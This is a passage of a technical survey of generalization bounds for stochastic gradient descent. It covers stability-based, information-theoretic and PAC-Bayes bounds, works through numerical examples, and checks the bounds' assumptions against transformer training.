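*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) analyses how the weights change during training. It compares two runs of SGD with one example per step, one on $S$ and one on $S'$. Both runs start from the same weights and pick the same positions in the dataset at every step. After $t$ steps, the distance between their weights is $\delta_t = \|w_t - w_t'\|$. If $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the losses of the two final models differ by at most $L\delta_T$ on any point, so it is enough to bound the expected value of $\delta_T$.

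At each step, with probability $1/n$, both runs pick the position where the datasets differ. Each run then moves by at most $\eta_t L$, so the distance between them grows by at most $2\eta_t L$. Otherwise both runs pick the same example $z$ and apply the same map, $G(w) = w - \eta_t \nabla \ell(w; z)$. The distance can still change, because the gradients at $w_t$ and $w_t'$ may differ.

For a convex loss with smoothness constant $\beta$, a shared example never increases the distance if $\eta_t \le 2/\beta$. Write $d$ for the difference between the two weight vectors and $g$ for the difference between the two gradients. Convexity and smoothness together imply $d \cdot g \ge \|g\|^2/\beta$, and therefore

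$$\|d - \eta_t g\|^2 = \|d\|^2 - 2\eta_t\, d\cdot g + \eta_t^2\|g\|^2 \le \|d\|^2 - \eta_t\Big(\frac{2}{\beta} - \eta_t\Big)\|g\|^2 \le \|d\|^2.$$

In one dimension, this means that two balls in the same bowl do not move apart unless the steps are large enough to overshoot. Only the differing example can separate the runs, and it adds at most $2\eta_t L/n$ to the expected distance at each step. Summing over the steps and multiplying by $L$ gives

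$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

With a constant step size $\eta$ and Lipschitz constant $L$, the bound is $2L^2\eta$ times the number of passes, so more data lower it only if the step size or the number of passes also goes down. For $L = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $n = 50{,}000$ examples, the bound is 0.02 after one pass and 0.2 after ten. Because the bound grows with the square of $L$, the one-pass bound would be 2 for $L = 10$.

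Since a small gap alone doesn't make a good model, Hardt and colleagues added the optimisation error, which is how far SGD remains from the lowest training risk. For the average of the weights over the run, the stability bound is about $\eta T L^2/n$, half of that for the final weights. Classical theory bounds the optimisation error by $D^2/(2\eta T) + \eta L^2/2$, where $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. With the best constant step size, the sum of these terms is

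$$\frac{DL}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{n + 2T}{T}}.$$

The second factor is $\sqrt3$ after one pass and approaches $\sqrt2$ after many, so further passes improve this guarantee on the excess risk by at most 18%. The step size must shrink as the number of passes grows, or the stability term dominates the bound.

A quadratic penalty on the weights makes a convex loss strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some $\gamma > 0$ in every direction. Each shared example then shrinks the distance by a factor of $1 - \eta\gamma$, and the bound becomes $2L^2/(\gamma n)$ for any number of steps. With $\gamma = 0.01$, $L = 1$ and 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.004.

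### When steps push the runs apart

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so two runs on opposite sides of a ridge move away from each other even if they see the same example. Smoothness limits how fast they separate, since the gradients at $w_t$ and $w_t'$ differ by at most $\beta\delta_t$. A step on a shared example therefore multiplies the distance $\delta_t$ by at most $1 + \eta_t\beta$, the *expansion factor*.

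With $\beta = 10$ and a step size of 0.01, the factor $1 + \beta\eta_t$ is 1.1. After 500 steps, a hundredth of a pass over 50,000 examples, an initial difference could be multiplied by $1.1^{500} \approx 5 \times 10^{20}$. The product of the factors is at most $\exp(\beta\sum_t \eta_t)$. To keep this bound from growing exponentially, the sum of the step sizes may increase only like $\ln T$, so the step size must fall like $1/t$.

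Hardt and colleagues take $\eta_t \le c/t$ and assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1. They also use the fact that the two runs are identical until they first reach the differing example. The probability of reaching it within the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$, and if it comes later, the remaining steps can stretch the difference by at most about $(T/t_0)^q$, where $q = \beta c$. This gives

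$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{\beta(n-1)}\,(T/t_0)^q + \frac{t_0}{n}.$$

A larger $t_0$ decreases the first term and increases the second. With a nearly optimal choice of $t_0$, the theorem is

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{q+1}{q\,(n-1)}\,\big(2cL^2\,T^q\big)^{1/(q+1)}.$$

For $\beta = 10$, $L = 1$, $c = 0.1$ and ten passes over 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.013. The 500,000 step sizes in this schedule add up to only 1.37, the same total as 137 steps of size 0.01, so the parameters hardly move. Raising $c$ to 1 makes every step ten times larger and increases the bound to 3.6, which is vacuous for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

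The objection from the random-label experiments also applies to this theorem, because uniform stability covers every possible dataset. The theorem could explain good performance on true labels only if training stopped before it could have fitted random ones. Fitting random labels did not take much longer than fitting true ones, so only a narrow range of training times would allow this explanation.

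Several common training techniques reduce the constants. Hardt and colleagues show that weight decay at rate $\mu$, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, replaces $\beta$ by $\beta - \mu$. Dropout, which they model as setting part of each gradient to zero at random, reduces the effective step length. Whether these reductions matter depends on how large the constants are without them.

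### Lower bounds and losses with kinks

In *Stability of SGD*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021; not the group behind the random-label experiments) show that a better proof could do little to avoid these limits for convex losses. They construct a smooth convex loss and two datasets for which $\varepsilon \ge \frac{L}{2n}\sum_t \eta_t$, which scales with the steps and the amount of data exactly as the upper bound does. The losses are quadratic, and the examples that differ between the datasets lie in a direction where nothing pulls the two runs back together. They note that practitioners don't commonly see generalisation deteriorate steadily during training, so the worst case is not typical.

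For non-convex losses with steps of $a/(\beta t)$, Zhang and colleagues improved the upper bound to $2L^2 T^a/n^{1+a}$ for runs that go through the examples in a random order. This bound is proportional to the number of passes raised to the power $a$, divided by $n$. For a fixed number of passes, it falls like $1/n$, whereas the earlier bound falls like $n^{-1/(1+a)}$. They also found a loss that matches this rate when $a$ is small.

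With constant steps, they proved that the exponential growth is real. There are non-convex smooth losses for which

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{e^{aT/2}}{n^2}$$

after more than one pass, where $a$ is proportional to the step size. The lower bounds for non-convex losses use quadratics with a direction of downward curvature, along which the runs keep separating. Cross-entropy cannot curve downwards for ever, because it never falls below zero. The result therefore rules out a better proof from smoothness alone, but it doesn't show that real networks are this unstable.

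Smoothness is also essential for convex losses. Many losses have kinks, where the gradient jumps, and ReLU units in neural networks add more by replacing negative numbers with zero. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) showed in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* that with kinks, a shared example can push two runs apart even if the loss is convex. Convexity still guarantees $d \cdot g \ge 0$, so one step adds at most $\eta^2\|g\|^2 \le 4\eta^2L^2$ to the squared distance. Over $T$ steps, shared examples can separate the runs by about $2\eta L\sqrt T$.

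For weights in a ball of radius 1 and $L = 1$, their bound on the expected distance is

$$\min\{1, T/n\}\,4\eta\sqrt T + \frac{4\eta T}{n},$$

and they prove a matching lower bound up to constants, provided that the number of weights is large enough. In the earlier example, with steps of 0.01 and one pass over 50,000 examples, the first term is 8.9, although two points in the ball are never more than 2 apart. The smooth analysis gave 0.02 for the same distance.

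Even the usual step size for a single pass, of order $1/\sqrt n$, gives a vacuous stability bound. Bassily and colleagues point out that classical theory still guarantees an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$ for a single pass with a suitable step size, so stability is sufficient for a small generalisation gap but not necessary. A stability argument can give the same rate if the algorithm takes many more, much smaller steps, for instance $n^2$ steps of size $n^{-3/2}$, which for 50,000 examples means 50,000 passes over the data.

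### Typical data and individual runs

Because the worst case is so pessimistic, Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used on-average stability instead. Their bound for non-convex losses has nearly the same form as that of Hardt and colleagues, with two changes. It multiplies the number of steps $T$ by the expected risk of the trained model, so a low risk tightens the bound. It can also replace $\beta$ with a smaller quantity that depends on the noise in the gradients and on the average curvature and the risk at the starting weights. Starting in a flat region with low risk therefore gives a better guarantee, which suggests choosing among pretrained models by their initial risk and curvature.

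They compared the two bounds for a convolutional network with 18,000 weights on the MNIST digits. The data-dependent bound was about ten times tighter, and starting from partly trained weights tightened it further. To compute the bounds, they recorded the largest gradient and curvature during training, which gave $L \approx 79$ and $\beta \approx 1{,}692$. With $\beta$ this large, even a constant step size of 0.001 allows an expansion factor of 2.7 per step, and a weight-decay rate of 0.1 would not noticeably reduce it.

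These numbers do not prove a bound for the network, because the values may be larger at other weights that a run could reach. The comparison also uses $c = 0.001$, while the theorem requires both $c \le 1/\beta \approx 0.0006$ and $c \le 1/\big(4(2\beta\ln T)^2\big)$. For 60,000 steps, the second condition limits $c$ to about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. The theorem also covers at most one pass. The experiment shows that typical curvature is much lower than the worst case, but it does not give a valid bound for a practical schedule.

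On-average stability limits only the expected gap. Uniform stability can also give high-probability bounds for the dataset actually observed, which is why Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced it. Their conversion multiplies $\varepsilon$ by about $\sqrt n$, so the guarantee is vacuous for an algorithm with $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt n$. Feldman and Vondrák in 2018 and 2019, and then Bousquet and others, reduced the $\sqrt n$ factor to logarithmic factors. The algorithm's random choices need separate treatment. In the non-smooth case, Bassily and colleagues' high-probability bound for random sampling lacks the factor $\min\{1, T/n\}$, because in an individual run the differing example may be drawn early, leaving many steps for the difference to grow.

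### Larger steps for homogeneous networks

Practitioners rarely use steps that shrink like $1/t$, because training becomes too slow. In *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) trained a standard image network on CIFAR10 and found that steps of order $1/\sqrt t$ converged faster and reached better accuracy than steps of order $1/t$. Earlier theorems allowed larger steps under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires a large gradient wherever the loss is well above its minimum. Ma and colleagues avoid this condition by using a symmetry of homogeneous networks.

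A network is *$H$-homogeneous* if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^H$. For example, doubling the weights of a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms multiplies its output by 8. In a two-class problem only the sign of the output matters, so the prediction depends on the direction $v = w/\|w\|$ and not on the length of $w$. Ma and colleagues therefore measure both risks on the unit sphere, at $v$ instead of $w$. On the sphere, the step size is effectively

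$$\tilde\eta_t = \eta_t\|w_t\|^{H-2}.$$

Their main theorem uses the loss $\max\{0, -y\,\Phi(w;x)\}$, where $\Phi$ is the network's output and $y = \pm1$ is the label. This loss is zero for correct predictions, and for wrong ones it pulls both the output and the weights towards zero. The labels are noisy, so some examples remain misclassified and the weights keep shrinking. If $H = 3$ and the length of the weights falls like $1/\sqrt t$, a step size of order $1/\sqrt t$ gives an effective step of order $1/t$. The original stability argument then works on the sphere. The directions of the weights still change as slowly as the older theorem requires, but the nominal steps can be larger.

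The weights shrink reliably only if the training loss does not become too small. Ma and colleagues assume that the lowest achievable population risk is positive and that the training loss on the sphere stays above half of it throughout training, which rules out interpolation. They also show that this assumption is hard to avoid if the generalisation gap is to vanish. If the training loss falls below half the lowest achievable population risk, the gap is at least half that risk.

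The same reasoning applies to benign overfitting, where a model fits noisy labels exactly but still has almost no excess risk. Its generalisation gap is at least as large as the unavoidable error from the noise, so no bound on the gap can be small, whether it is based on stability or another method.

The theorem allows several passes in principle, with a bound proportional to $T^{m/(m+1)}/n$, but the exponent is close to 1 if $m$ is large. Ma and colleagues give all the constants for a toy loss with values between 1 and 2.8 on the sphere. For that loss, $m$ is at least 34, and the bound after one pass over 50,000 examples is about 0.88. Reducing it to 0.1 would take more than $10^{37}$ examples. The result shows that stability can be proved for step sizes closer to those used in practice, but it does not show that the proof gives useful bounds.

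### Momentum and heavy-tailed noise

Most training runs do not use the plain SGD update. With *momentum*, the algorithm moves along a running sum of past gradients,

$$m_t = \theta m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta m_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the current gradient and $\theta$ is typically around 0.9. An unusual example now influences many later steps, and its total weight is $1/(1-\theta)$, or ten times that of a single step. Hardt and colleagues had conjectured that momentum might speed up training at the expense of generalisation.

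Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, bounded the cost for smooth convex losses. If $w_t^{(i)}$ is the result of training on $S^{(i)}$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big\|w_{t+1} - w_{t+1}^{(i)}\big\|^2 \le \left(\frac{2(1+\theta)^2}{(1-\theta)^3} + \frac{t}{(1-\theta)^2 n}\right)\frac{8e\beta\eta^2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_S(w_k)\big].$$

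Momentum therefore increases the bound on the distance by a factor of at most $(1-\theta)^{-3/2}$, up to constants, which is about 32 for $\theta = 0.9$. This comparison holds $\eta$ fixed, but momentum also makes the total movement about ten times larger. If we reduce $\eta$ tenfold to compensate, the formula gives a factor of 4.9 after one pass and 1.3 after a hundred.

The proof does not need a finite Lipschitz constant. For a $\beta$-smooth non-negative loss, $\|\nabla\ell\|^2 \le 2\beta\ell$, so examples with a small loss have small gradients. The bound therefore depends on the training risks along the path, and a run that lowers them quickly is more stable. With a suitable step size, Lei and colleagues obtain an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$, which is the best possible rate in general.

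Lei and colleagues also discuss an apparent contradiction with an earlier result by Attia and Koren, who proved that Nesterov's variant of momentum, which computes the gradient at a look-ahead point, can be exponentially unstable even on smooth convex losses. That result concerns full-batch gradients and the worst pair of datasets, whereas Lei and colleagues bound an average over datasets for stochastic gradients. Neither result covers momentum on the non-convex losses of neural networks.

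The noise in the gradients can cause a separate problem. Measurements on deep networks suggest that a few examples produce extremely large gradients, so that the variance of the noise may be infinite. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, assume only that the $p$-th power of the noise has a finite mean, for some $p$ between 1 and 2. Their bound concerns the gradient of the risk instead of the risk itself:

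$$\mathbb{E}\big\|\nabla R(A(S)) - \nabla \hat R_S(A(S))\big\| \le 4\varepsilon_g + C_p\,\sigma_p\, n^{-(p-1)/p}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_g$ measures how much the gradient of the loss changes when one example changes, $\sigma_p$ is the size of the noise, and $C_p$ is a constant between 1 and 3. The last term shows how heavy tails weaken the bound. With a million examples, its power of $n$ equals 0.001 for $p = 2$ and 0.01 for $p = 1.5$.

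A small gradient of the population risk means that the model is near a flat point, which may be a good minimum, a poor one or a saddle. The bound therefore does not limit the loss on new data. The stability part of the proof is also crude. Chen and colleagues analyse clipped SGD, which shortens every gradient longer than a threshold. The two runs are identical unless they pick the differing example at least once, which has probability at most $T/n$. If they do pick it, the proof uses only the limit that clipping places on how far each run can move. To make the final bound small, Chen and colleagues take about $n^{1/3}$ steps, so with a million examples SGD would use about a hundred of them. Even for $p = 2$, the resulting rate is $n^{-1/12}$, or about 0.3 before constants.

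### The assumptions applied to a transformer

We can compare the assumptions of these theorems with the architecture and usual training of transformers, the networks behind current language models, though none of the theorems is specific to transformers.

| Assumption | Role in the proofs | Transformer trained on text |
|---|---|---|
| Independent examples | Allows swapping a training example for a new one | Plausible for whole documents, false for tokens |
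| Bounded loss | Limits the damage if the runs separate early | Holds after smoothing the predictions |
| Finite $L$ | Limits each step and the effect of weight differences on the loss | Fails if the weights can be arbitrarily large |
| Finite $\beta$ | Limits the expansion factor | Fails if the weights can be arbitrarily large |
| Convexity | Keeps shared examples from separating the runs | Fails |
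| Steps of order $1/t$ | Keep the total expansion under control without convexity | Unusual in practice |
| Plain gradient steps | Make both runs apply the same map to the weights | Adam's steps also depend on earlier gradients |
| Homogeneity | Allows steps of order $1/\sqrt t$ | Fails because of softmax and normalisation |

The assumptions about $L$, $\beta$ and convexity all fail because a transformer multiplies weights by other weights. The smallest example has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and predicts one of two tokens with score $ab$. Its cross-entropy is $\ln(1 + e^{-ab})$ if the first token is correct. At $a = 0$, the derivative with respect to $a$ is $-b/2$ and the second derivative is $b^2/4$. For $b = 100$ these are $-50$ and 2,500, and their sizes grow without limit as $b$ grows. The loss is also not convex, since it is about 0.0001 at both $(3, 3)$ and $(-3, -3)$ but 0.69 halfway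 between them.

A proof could restrict the weights to a bounded region, where $L$ and $\beta$ are finite. Both constants may still be extremely large, and reusing the same weights at every position can increase them further. Clipping the gradients limits the size of each step, but the proof of Hardt and colleagues also uses $L$ to bound the difference in loss between two sets of weights by the distance between them. Clipping does not help with this second use of $L$ because it does not change the loss function.

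The step sizes are a problem even with moderate constants. Language-model training usually raises the step size briefly and then lowers it over the rest of the run, so the sum of the step sizes grows in proportion to the number of steps. In a run of 100,000 steps with an average step size of 0.00015, the sum is 15. If plain SGD used this schedule on a loss with $\beta = 10$, the product of the expansion factors could reach about $e^{150} \approx 10^{65}$.

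Training on text comes closer to satisfying Ma and colleagues' condition on the training loss. In a single pass over a large corpus, the training loss stays near the entropy of the text, well above half the best achievable value. Many passes over a small corpus can push it below that level. But the network is not homogeneous in either case, because doubling all the weights in an attention layer changes which tokens the layer attends to rather than just rescaling its output.

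Even without these technical obstacles, uniform stability would be the wrong measure for a model that memorises unusual texts. Suppose training repeats a document full of random serial numbers until the model's loss on it is 0.1 nats per token. A model trained without that document has a loss of 5 nats per token on it. Then $\varepsilon$ is at least 4.9 nats per token, however many other documents there are. On-average stability weights such documents by how common they are. If one document in a thousand is of this kind, they add about 0.005 nats per token to the expected generalisation gap.

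## Bounds from noise and from the information stored in the weights

A model that has memorised a document full of serial numbers stores those numbers in its weights, so the weights contain information about the training set. Information-theoretic bounds limit the generalisation gap in terms of the amount of this information. They depend on the data distribution as well as the algorithm, so unlike bounds based on uniform stability, they can give different values for true and random labels.

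The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \mathbb{E}_P[\ln(P/Q)]$ measures how far a distribution $P$ is from another distribution $Q$. It is zero if they are equal and infinite if $P$ gives positive probability to something that $Q$ rules out. The *mutual information* $I(S;W)$ between the training set $S$ and the trained weights $W$ is the divergence between two distributions of pairs. In one, the weights come from training on $S$. In the other, they come from training on a separate dataset from the same source. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that

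$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R(W) - \hat R_S(W)]\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\, I(S;W)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of independent training examples, and $\sigma$ is a constant such that, for any fixed weights, the loss on a random example has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. A loss between $a$ and $b$ satisfies this with $\sigma = (b-a)/2$, which is 0.5 for an error rate and 7.7 for the smoothed cross-entropy with a maximum of 15.4 nats.

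The proof rests on the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for any function $F$ with finite expectations:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) \ge \mathbb{E}_P[F] - \ln \mathbb{E}_Q[e^F].$$

Let $P$ be the distribution of the real pairs, $Q$ that of the independent pairs, and $F$ the generalisation gap multiplied by a number $\lambda$. Under $P$, the mean of $F$ is $\lambda g$, where $g$ is the expected gap. Under $Q$, the weights are independent of the dataset, so the gap has mean zero, and averaging over $n$ independent examples reduces its spread to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The last term is then at most $\lambda^2\sigma^2/(2n)$, which gives $I(S;W) \ge \lambda g - \lambda^2\sigma^2/(2n)$. The right-hand side is largest when $\lambda = ng/\sigma^2$, which gives the theorem, $I(S;W) \ge ng^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A bound for text generated by a Markov chain needs a substitute for the step that averages over independent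 examples.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on the information stored in the weights for a given gap. The Inception network that fitted random labels had a gap of about 0.90. If that gap is typical, its weights held at least $2 \times 0.90^2 \approx 1.6$ nats per training image, compared with the $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats in a random label. With true labels the gap was 0.14, so the lower bound is only 0.04 nats per image.

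The theorem limits the expected gap, and a guarantee for a single training run costs much more. According to Xu and Raginsky, the gap is at most $\alpha$ with probability $1-\delta$ if

$$n \ge \frac{8\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\left(\frac{I(S;W)}{\delta} + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

Suppose the weights of a large classifier store 0.01 nats of information per training example. The expected error gap is then at most 0.07, but the bound that holds with 95% confidence is much weaker, at about 0.63.

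### Infinite information and how noise removes it

For a deterministic algorithm with continuous weights, the mutual information is usually infinite. One example is an algorithm that outputs the average of $n$ standard Gaussian numbers. Given the dataset, the output is a single point. Over all datasets, the output has a continuous distribution, which gives every point probability zero, so the divergence between the two distributions is infinite. The algorithm hardly overfits, but its output specifies the average to infinitely many decimal places.

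Randomly ordering the batches doesn't make the information finite if the starting weights are fixed, because there are only finitely many orders and each leads to a single setting of the weights. Random starting weights may make the information finite, but then it is very hard to calculate. On a computer, the weights have finite precision, so the information cannot exceed the number of bits that store them, but this limit gives the same vacuous bound as counting every possible weight setting. A much shorter description of the trained model would give a tighter bound, and code-length bounds use this fact.

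Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$ to the average hides its later decimal places, and the information becomes $\tfrac12\ln(1 + 1/(n\tau^2))$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the noise is no larger than the average's sampling error. The information is then 0.35 nats, and the bound for a loss between 0 and 1 is 0.004.

In *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, the algorithm adds such noise at every step:

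$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t g_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the batch gradient and every coordinate of $\varepsilon_t$ has standard deviation $\tau_t$. Pensia, Jog and Loh showed in 2018 how to sum the information over the steps. The final weights reveal no more than the whole path does, and by the chain rule the information in the path is the sum of what each step adds, given the earlier ones.

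To bound one term, imagine an observer who knows $w_t$ and the source of the data but not the training set. The observer predicts a step along the population gradient $\nabla R(w_t)$, plus noise. The real step follows $g_t$. The prediction and the real step are therefore Gaussians whose centres are $\eta_t\|g_t - \nabla R(w_t)\|$ apart, and the divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance divided by $2\tau_t^2$. Write $V_t$ for the expected value of $\|g_t - \nabla R(w_t)\|^2$. In the form given by Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, the expected gap is at most

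$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\eta_t^2}{\tau_t^2} V_t}.$$

The bound does not grow exponentially, even if the loss is not convex, because fresh noise hides part of every step. For a single pass with constant $\eta$ and $\tau$ and batches of size $b$, the bound is $\sigma(\eta/\tau)\sqrt v/b$, where $v$ is the variance of a single example's gradient. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $v = 1$, $\tau = \eta$ and one example per step, the bound is 0.5.

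In later passes, $V_t$ is no longer a pure variance, because the weights already depend on the examples in the batch. When the weights fit the training data perfectly, every batch gradient may be zero while the population gradient is not. In that case, $V_t$ equals the squared length of the population gradient, and larger batches do not reduce it.

The noise also raises the training risk. If Langevin dynamics runs long enough with small steps and suitably scaled noise, it samples approximately from the *Gibbs distribution*, whose density is proportional to $Q(w)\,e^{-\gamma \hat R_S(w)}$ for some fixed starting distribution $Q$. For losses between 0 and 1, Xu and Raginsky cite a bound of $\gamma/(2n)$ on the expected gap of this distribution, which is 0.05 for $\gamma = 5{,}000$ and $n = 50{,}000$ examples. But near a minimum, each direction in which the loss curves appreciably adds about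 $1/(2\gamma) = 0.0001$ to the training risk. A thousand such directions add 0.1, so with a million weights, the training risk can stay low at this noise level only if nearly all directions are flat.

### Noise that exists only in the proof

Neu and colleagues avoided this cost by leaving SGD unchanged and adding the noise only in the analysis. Next to the real weights $w_t$ they define a virtual path,

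$$\tilde w_{t+1} = \tilde w_t - \eta_t g_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

in which $g_t$ is still the gradient at the real weights. The virtual path therefore ends at $w_T + \xi$, where $\xi$ is the sum of all the noise. The information bound applies to $w_T + \xi$, and a penalty covers the difference between its gap and that of $w_T$:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R(w_T) - \hat R_S(w_T)]\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\eta_t^2}{\tau_t^2}(V_t + \Gamma_t)} + \big|\Delta_{\text{new}} - \Delta_{\text{train}}\big|.$$

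The two $\Delta$ terms are the average changes in loss on new data and on training data when $\xi$ is added to the final weights. The term $\Gamma_t$ is the expected squared change in the population gradient when the noise accumulated so far is added to $w_t$. It appears because the observer now sees only the virtual weights, and so predicts the gradient at a point slightly away from $w_t$.

The bound does not need a Lipschitz constant, and it holds for every noise level fixed in advance, so the analyst can choose the level that gives the smallest bound. More noise reduces the contribution of $V_t$ but increases the penalty. If all we know about the curvature is the smoothness constant $\beta$, the bound is poor. For a network with $d$ weights, the penalty can reach $\beta d$ times the variance of the accumulated noise. In the $\Gamma_t$ terms the noise level cancels, which leaves a contribution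 of about

$$2\sigma\beta\eta T\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}.$$

For an error-like loss with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 10$, a million weights, 50,000 examples and only 50 steps of size 0.01, this is about 16. Unlike stability bounds, this result depends on the number of weights. Real networks are much less sensitive in most directions than this calculation assumes, but a proof has to show that.

For smooth losses and a single pass, Neu and colleagues obtain a rate of $n^{-1/3}$ with one example per step and steps of order $1/n$. With batches of $\sqrt n$ examples and steps of order $1/\sqrt n$, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$. In both cases the step sizes add up to a constant however large the dataset is, so these guarantees, like those from stability, apply to runs that move the weights very little. With small batches and the more usual steps of order $1/\sqrt n$, the bound does not shrink to zero as $n$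 grows.

The formula also gives a smaller bound for larger batches, although training with smaller batches often leads to better generalisation in practice. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, tested a tighter version of the bound on ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR10. As they reduced the batch size, the actual generalisation gap fell but the bound rose. The term that sums gradient variances over the run caused this mismatch, while the term for sensitivity at the end of training followed the gap to some extent.

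### Noise adapted to the run

A network's loss may hardly change in one direction and rise steeply in another. Noise of equal size in all directions must then be small enough for the steepest one, even though flatter directions could tolerate more. Neu and colleagues also allow the variance to differ by direction, but their covariance matrices $\Sigma_t$ must be fixed before training. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, Partohaghighi (2026) lets $\Sigma_t$ depend on all earlier weights, batches and gradients, though not on the current batch. The virtual noise can, for example, be scaled using a running average of each weight's squared gradients, as Adam's step sizes are.

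This freedom has a price. The observer in the proof must not use the training set, but the adapted noise depends on it. The observer therefore has to predict with some other matrix $\Sigma_t^{\text{ref}}$, and each step adds a mismatch cost to the information:

$$C_t = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{tr}\big((\Sigma_t^{\text{ref}})^{-1}\Sigma_t\big) - d + \ln\frac{\det\Sigma_t^{\text{ref}}}{\det\Sigma_t}\right].$$

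The term $C_t$ is zero if the observer can work out $\Sigma_t$ without the data, for instance from the virtual path. Otherwise it can be large. If the real variance is 10% above the reference in each of a million directions, $C_t$ is about 2,300 nats per step. Fifty such steps on 50,000 examples are enough to raise the bound on an error rate to above 1.

The refinement allows the noise to be fitted to the path that SGD took and gives the exact penalty for doing so. It doesn't prove that any particular rule for fitting the noise gives a smaller bound. Partohaghighi suggests ways to estimate the terms during training but describes the results as diagnostics, not certified bounds. The training algorithm is still plain SGD, so the theorem doesn't cover Adam itself.

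Peng and colleagues go further and let the perturbation depend on everything in the run, including the training set and the final weights. The perturbation can then be optimised for each trained network, whereas earlier bounds needed one compromise for all networks that training might produce. Differences between independently trained networks add little to the resulting bound if they lie in flat directions.

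They evaluated the bound with six ResNet-18 networks for each setting, trained on different parts of CIFAR10. The bound followed the actual generalisation gap as the batch size changed and was only slightly larger. But nearly all of the bound consisted of a penalty that contains the population gradient, which they estimated on validation data. Anyone who has such data can estimate the gap directly. The experiment supports the link between flatness and generalisation, but it does not show that the bound can guarantee a network's performance from its training data alone.

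### PAC-Bayes bounds

The mutual information compares the trained weights with their average distribution over all possible training sets, which nobody knows. A PAC-Bayes bound replaces this average with a distribution $Q$ that we choose before seeing the data, called the prior. Training then produces a distribution $P$ over weights, for example a Gaussian cloud around the SGD solution. Chen, Mo and Yang (2025), in *The Generalization Error Bound for a Stochastic Gradient Descent Family*, state the inequality that David McAllester proved in 1999. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

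$$\big|R(P) - \hat R_S(P)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}},$$

where $R(P)$ and $\hat R_S(P)$ are the risks averaged over weights drawn from $P$. The inequality holds for all $P$ at once, so we may choose $P$ after seeing the data. The average of $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ over training sets equals $I(S;W)$ plus the divergence between the average output distribution and $Q$. Mutual information is therefore what the best possible prior would give. If $P$ is a single model from a countable list, the divergence is $\ln(1/Q(h))$, as in the bound that favours simple models.

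Suppose $Q$ and $P$ are Gaussian clouds of the same width $s$, centred on the initial and the trained weights. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \frac{\|w_T - w_0\|^2}{2s^2}.$$

If the weights moved a distance of 10, $s = 0.05$ and there are 50,000 examples, the divergence is 20,000 and the bound on the gap is 0.45. Doubling $s$ to 0.1 halves the bound to 0.22, but it may also raise the training risk of the cloud.

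Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used this trade-off in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* to compute the first non-vacuous bounds for modern networks with many more weights than training examples. They started from an SGD solution, gave each weight its own Gaussian noise, and adjusted the means and variances by gradient descent on the bound. The task was to separate the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, with 55,000 training images. For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units and about 471,000 weights, the randomised version had a training error of 2.8%, a test error of 3.4% and an error bound of 16.1%. With the divergence of 5,144 nats, McAllester's inequality would give a bound of about 24%, but they used a sharper form. With random labels the bound was vacuous, as it should be.

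The bound was far above the test error. It applied to a network that draws new weights for every prediction, produced by a second round of training designed to improve the bound. It did not cover the original network found by SGD, which had a test error of 1.8%. The bound showed that a solution near the SGD weights needed little information about the data, but this was not derived from the steps of SGD.

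Chen, Mo and Yang tried to use the randomness of SGD as the cloud. Near a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, a constant step size keeps the weights fluctuating, and for small steps their long-run distribution is approximately Gaussian. This gives a bound that does not depend on the number of steps. The variance of the cloud is proportional to the step size, so very small steps make the cloud narrow and the divergence large, whereas smaller steps always tighten stability bounds. The argument assumes that SGD settles around one minimum and that the resulting clouds have similar shapes for different training sets. In large networks, the loss is nearly flat in many directions, and the cloud may take extremely long to settle along them.

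### Flat minima and rescaling

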